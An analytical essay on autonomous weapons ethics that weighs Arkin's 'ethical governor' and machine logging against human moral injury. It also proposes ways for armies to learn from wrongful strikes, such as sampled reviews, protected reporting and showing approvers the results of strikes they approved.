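Some roboticists and philosophers think armies would be better off without human operators, even though an autonomous weapon may leave investigators with no operator to question. A machine can't panic, avenge a friend or feel ashamed, and it can store everything its sensors pick up. Since soldiers' distress has been an unreliable warning, an army might do better to let machines kill and to learn from their logs.

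### The case for delegation

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has developed this proposal in the most detail. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Machines don't need to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when they are unsure. They may have better sensors, they feel no fear or anger, and they need not distort new information to fit their expectations. They can also combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and they could watch the soldiers working alongside them and report violations.

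He compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq, about 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for hurting or killing an innocent civilian, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not say yes. Anyone who relies on human witnesses to correct an army has to account for those last two figures.

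A Patriot crew's 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado supports Arkin's first reason. The crew fired because they thought a missile was coming at them. An uncrewed battery could have waited, risking only equipment.

A second argument concerns what armies owe their own members. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, and should therefore use drones where they work as well as crewed aircraft. Erich Riesen extends this duty to psychological and moral risk in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the Blog of the APA. He argues that an army would have strong reasons to use a machine that obeyed the laws of war as well as drone crews do on average, because fewer young people would have to live with having killed. Guilt would move up to commanders, companies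 and governments, where he thinks it belongs.

The last two arguments are about learning. A machine can record what information it used and which options it rejected, which a frightened soldier can't reliably do. A soldier who learns from a mistake may teach his platoon, while engineers can send a software correction to every machine at once.

### How Arkin's governor works

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe software that sits between a robot's ordinary controls and its weapons. They call it an "ethical governor", after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. People must first authorize lethal force and accept responsibility for it. When the robot's controls then propose an attack, the governor works through these steps:

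1. **Evidence.** It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted area or close to a hospital.
2. **Identification.** It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds fire and may try to get a better look.
3. **Prohibitions.** It compares the attack with rules drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Breaking even one of them blocks the attack.
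4. **Obligation.** It checks whether at least one rule of engagement requires an attack. The robot may not fire merely because nothing forbids it.
5. **Proportionality.** It searches for the weapon, firing pattern and release position that would probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If no option is acceptable, the robot does not fire.
6. **Notification.** When it blocks an attack, it alerts the operator and the robot's planning software to the rule at stake.

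Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. In one test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule protected the cemetery as a cultural site. In another, the governor found a way to bomb a convoy without damaging a nearby hospital or apartment building, although the blast could still have killed people in a taxi.

The governor allowed the danger to the taxi because the researchers had given it a table of how much civilian harm to allow at each level of target priority. Their values were hypothetical, but in a real war somebody would have to set them. Israeli officers said their army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and the governor would enforce that limit as strictly as a limit of zero.

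The design also assumes that a robot can tell a fighter from a civilian, which Arkin and colleagues acknowledged was beyond existing technology in most situations. In UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin wrote that battlefield use was probably a decade or two away. Armies may not wait that long to use autonomous weapons. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia could recognize objects, but the Ukrainians who examined it did not report finding anything like a governor.

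### What the machine would record

Suppose a governor had checked the American strike on the school in Minab. Even with a rule against attacking schools, it would have allowed the strike, because the official database listed the building as a military site. The log would have recorded a lawful strike on a correctly identified target. Investigators could have used it to trace the error to the database, but only after learning from another source that the building was a school.

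Arkin's group tried to make a machine respond to its mistakes. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype that uses simulated guilt to change a robot's behaviour. Barker writes in *Robotic Guilt*, a blog post about a New York Times report, that guilt builds up when a weapon causes destruction that differs too much from what the program expected, and that past a certain threshold the robot stops using the weapon. This is the closest the proposal comes to moral feedback, since harm would lead to restraint without any soldier having to suffer.

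But the robot's simulated guilt depends on information about what its weapon did. Aerial video often misses dead civilians, as the reviews of strikes in Afghanistan showed, so a robot relying on it would register no guilt about a family killed under a collapsed roof. Arkin's group also suggested raising the robot's guilt when a person criticized it. That could take account of what survivors knew, if someone in the army passed it on.

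Arkin's idea that machines could report human violations is more promising, because a machine has no friends in the platoon and no career to lose. It might also deter soldiers who knew it was recording. But the survey he cites concerns only whether soldiers would speak up. The air force lawyer in the Baghuz case did speak up, and he eventually took his complaint to the Senate. A machine would send its report where the army had told it to, and would not take it elsewhere if nobody responded.

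Somebody could also switch the limits off. When an interviewer for the Italian Fondazione Bassetti raised this, Arkin replied that a commander can tell his troops to do something unethical too. With a machine, he said, there should at least be a clear line of responsibility. That is an advantage if prosecutors or the public can obtain the record, but they may not be able to. The Pentagon had still not published its report on the Minab strike more than seven months afterward.

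*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. It recommends logs that nobody can secretly alter, but only as support for accountability. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, doubts that anyone would read them. He expects officers to find a machine's decisions extremely difficult to audit, and to see no point in auditing a system they already trust. The Pentagon's civilian casualty files make this prediction plausible. Most recorded no lesson, even though they were much shorter and simpler than the logs of an autonomous force would be.

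The benefit of a correction therefore depends mainly on how soon people discover that they need one. For example, a force might make 500 attacks a day with a software fault that sends 1% of them to the wrong target, and the update to fix it might take an hour. If reviewers find the fault in three days, it will have caused 15 wrongful attacks, compared with about 900 if they take six months.

Machines that share software also share its faults, so with identical data they will tend to make the same mistake. Different analysts make different mistakes, so one may catch what another missed. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz add that AI systems improve through error, so other people may die from the errors that lead to improvements. Frequent updates also make it harder to verify that the current version works.

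### Killing without anger

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and fear have caused many atrocities, but they object that Arkin's side of the debate overlooks atrocities committed calmly. During the Second Boer War, British forces swept the countryside in organized drives, measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and removed the civilians who might sustain the guerrillas. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave soldiers a reason to count dead villagers as enemies. Arkin himself lists pressure for a high body count among the causes of war crimes, and the people choosing his robot's targets would still feel that pressure even though the robot would not.

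Renic and Schwarz apply Kelman's account of how organizations weaken moral restraint to autonomous weapons. They argue that such weapons would weaken that restraint further by turning people into objects to classify and leaving operators few occasions for doubt. Doubt about whether someone is a fighter gives a person a chance to hold back. Renic and Schwarz do not claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

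The history supports only part of this argument. People ran the systems in South Africa and Vietnam and pulled the triggers, so these cases can't show that a machine would have been worse. Soldiers also shoot in uncertain cases, when Arkin's governor is supposed to hold fire. But the history does show that a lack of passion does little to protect civilians from an army with a bad goal or a bad measure of success.

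Güneysu's own concern is "moral deskilling", the loss of ethical judgement through lack of practice. He builds on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that soldiers acquire military virtues by repeatedly facing situations that call for them. Nigel Biggar replies that soldiers will develop different skills instead. Other critics call the loss speculative, and Güneysu's evidence for it comes mostly from civilian work such as nursing. He also sees early signs of deskilling among Israeli troops in Gaza, but in one of his examples soldiers filmed the demolition of buildings as a birthday present for a comrade's daughter, which required no AI. He accepts that the army's culture and its overwhelming superiority also contributed.

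If he is right about deskilling, the proposal to learn from logs has a further problem. Reviewers would need good judgement to notice that a strike had followed every rule and was still wrong, but they would have had little practice making such decisions themselves.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026), Schwarz asks what responsibility involves beyond obeying the law. She traces the word to a Latin term for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects, as people rather than data points. She thinks efforts to build "responsible AI" focus too much on legal compliance. On her view, an army could keep a perfect log and still not have answered to the parents in Minab.

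British targeting doctrine makes a similar distinction. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) explains that a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. A lawful strike might still split an alliance or lose the cooperation of local people. Arkin's governor mainly checks whether a strike would be lawful. Summers thinks existing human oversight can't keep up with AI targeting. He wants governments to redesign it and agree now on which judgements people should continue to make.

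A person can also admit a mistake without being asked. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. His men had been fighting for 20 hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos heard a panicked call on the radio and immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

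Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in what he was hearing, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close combat. His error supports Arkin's view as much as his own, since he misread the evidence while exhausted and under threat. His response afterwards supports his own view better, because he immediately gave his commander an honest account, before any investigator had asked for it. But the people he had harmed were fellow Rangers with a radio. If they had been Afghan villagers on the next ridge, he might never have known that he had anything to admit.

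### Whether machines would spare soldiers from moral injury

Several supporters of autonomous weapons assume that soldiers will not suffer from killing if they do not do it themselves. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, say such weapons could relieve soldiers of "the burden of killing" and so of the risk of moral injury. Paul Scharre, who has written a book on these weapons, presumes that fewer soldiers would suffer if machines did the killing, but he also asks what sort of people we would be if we handed it over to them.

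*Conscientious Centaurs*, by the US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander, argues that soldiers may still feel responsible for what a machine does. It offers three main grounds:

- **Acting as one.** The philosopher Bruno Latour treated a person and a tool as a single actor. A Marine can't steer a bullet after firing it but still feels that he killed the person it hit. A commander can likewise feel responsible for Marines acting out of his sight.
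- **Attachment.** Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names, held funeral-like rituals for destroyed ones and, on rare occasions, risked their own lives to protect them.
- **Moral luck.** In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child who runs into the road. He is not at fault, but we would think less of him if he felt nothing.

None of this is data on people who operate autonomous weapons. The attachment evidence fits the argument least well, because mourning a robot that saved your life is very different from feeling guilty about people it killed. The lorry driver is a better comparison, but he knows about the child, and people can feel responsible for a machine's actions only if they find out what those actions were. The Russians who launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia had no picture from it and may never have learned that it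 killed a student.

Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, describes a different possible injury in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026). Soldiers may suffer from "nominal responsibility without genuine control" because they have to answer for fast decisions they could barely influence. He cautions that whether AI increases moral injury is still an open question. The drone surveys can't settle it because drone crews still choose when to fire.

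The US Army has begun to prepare anyway. In September 2026, some of its chaplains in Europe and Africa attended a small conference on the moral and spiritual effects of missions that use AI. The training covered the dissociation troops can feel when they fly drones through a first-person camera, and automated systems that leave troops less time to think about what they are doing. The training may help the chaplains recognize people in trouble.

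The injury Kirkpatrick describes could also be more useful to an army than ordinary guilt, because it would point to a particular defect. An officer who says he had 20 seconds and no way to check the target has identified something his commanders could change. Chaplains keep what they are told confidential, so the army would have to ask him separately, without putting his career at risk.

### Relying on soldiers' suffering

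Riesen's argument is awkward for anyone who wants humans rather than machines to do the killing because an army can learn from soldiers' distress. If a machine could do the job equally well, the army would be using its soldiers' guilt as a warning signal. Many of those soldiers would be very young, and few would have had any say in the war.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* defends moral injury as a sign that people still take violence seriously, and argues that the burden of killing has historically restrained violence. But the burden often falls on people who have no power to restrain it. The German policemen at Józefów and the guards in Oklahoma suffered while others decided whether the killing would continue, and their superiors mostly learned how to make the work easier to bear.

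A chemical plant should install a detector to find gas leaks rather than rely on its workers' damaged lungs, and it should treat anyone who falls ill. But it would be foolish to give the workers something that destroyed their sense of smell. Similarly, an army can try to prevent lasting injury without trying to stop its members from being troubled by what they do. It should not give them drugs to suppress remorse, which *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* also warns against. When members are distressed, the army should ask what they saw as well as how they are sleeping.

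Soldiers already accept a risk of death to protect other people, and they might reasonably accept some moral risk for the same purpose. But an army can't justify exposing them to that risk and then ignoring what they learned.

The interests of the people under attack matter more than either consideration. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* points out that a commander who refuses a more discriminating machine accepts avoidable deaths to protect himself morally. If autonomous weapons did kill far fewer civilians, it would be wrong to reject them to preserve soldiers' guilt.

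Riesen, though, requires only that machines match the average performance of systems under human control. If two forces started with the same error rate, and one learned nothing while the other cut its errors by 10% a year, then after five years the second would make about 59 errors for every 100 made by the first. Judging by the casualty files, human forces have seldom learned nearly that fast, so this is more a reason to build better ways of learning into both kinds of force than to prefer people.

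His hope that guilt will spread to more people is also less attractive than it sounds. He prefers an 11-member panel of ethicists, civilians and officers to a lone commander, even if both would make the same choice, because he thinks the badness of guilt, like that of pain, rises faster than its amount. In his view, it is less bad for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred.

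Spreading responsibility may protect people's well-being, but someone with a hundredth of the guilt may also have much less motive to speak up. Riesen grants that diffused responsibility might make a drone pilot more careless, but argues that it can't affect a machine. It can still affect the engineers who test the machine and the officers who launch it. In Oklahoma, nine teams shared the work of an execution, and nobody stopped the wrong drug from reaching the prisoner.

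### Other ways to get the information

Armies have tried most of the obvious substitutes for human distress in some form, usually without giving them much authority or keeping them going under pressure.

| Substitute | Has anyone tried it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review after each strike | Partly | Israeli officers said the army dropped it for junior targets, and the Pentagon had not ordered a full damage assessment for Minab by early July |
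| Protected reporting | Partly | The Pentagon has an inspector general's hotline, but an evaluator who pressed the Baghuz case says he lost his job |
| Outside casualty tracking | Yes | Journalists and groups such as Airwars found deaths that the military had missed or rejected |
| Named responsibility | In some settings | The US Navy holds a captain responsible for a collision even if she was asleep, but for each American target in Iran the database named only a responsible agency |
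| Showing approvers the results | For some drone crews | People involved in American strikes often never saw the investigation's findings |

Outside tracking has the best record, because no commander can cancel it. It works poorly where journalists can't travel, and an army can refuse to respond. Its reports also reach the public long after the officers who approved a strike have moved on to other targets.

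A mandatory review would be quicker, but an air force hitting hundreds of targets a day could not investigate them all properly. It could investigate a random sample instead. If investigators fully examined 50 strikes out of 1,000, and 10% of all the strikes had hit the wrong people, they would be almost certain to find at least one error. If only 2% had, the chance of finding one would still be about 64%. Sampling would not depend on a witness being brave enough to complain or a reporter being able to reach the site. Investigators would need evidence beyond the attacker's video, such as telephone interviews with survivors and satellite images from before and after the strike. They should also report to someone outside the command whose strikes they were checking.

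Protected reporting would still be needed, because a random sample could easily miss a single massacre. The protection has to cover the job and security clearance of whoever makes the report, and the report has to go to an office that can order a pause. The ombudsman that Oklahoma's grand jury proposed for executions would have served a similar purpose.

Naming one person responsible for each target could prevent the confusion that left a school on the American list for years. But it could also create a scapegoat, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone. The named person would need enough time to check the target and the authority to remove it from the list. An officer who had to sign for a target every 20 seconds would have neither and would still be blamed.

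Showing approvers the results is the least tested of these measures and perhaps the cheapest. An officer could receive a monthly list of the strikes he had approved, with what investigators had since learned about who was there. He would not need to watch children die, which would conflict with the duty to protect him. If he found that three of his last 50 targets had been the wrong people, he might check the next ones more slowly. No published trial has tested this with officers who approve targets suggested by software. Researchers could test it at little cost in the experiments on trust in AI, by telling half the participants after each simulated strike whether the robot had been right.
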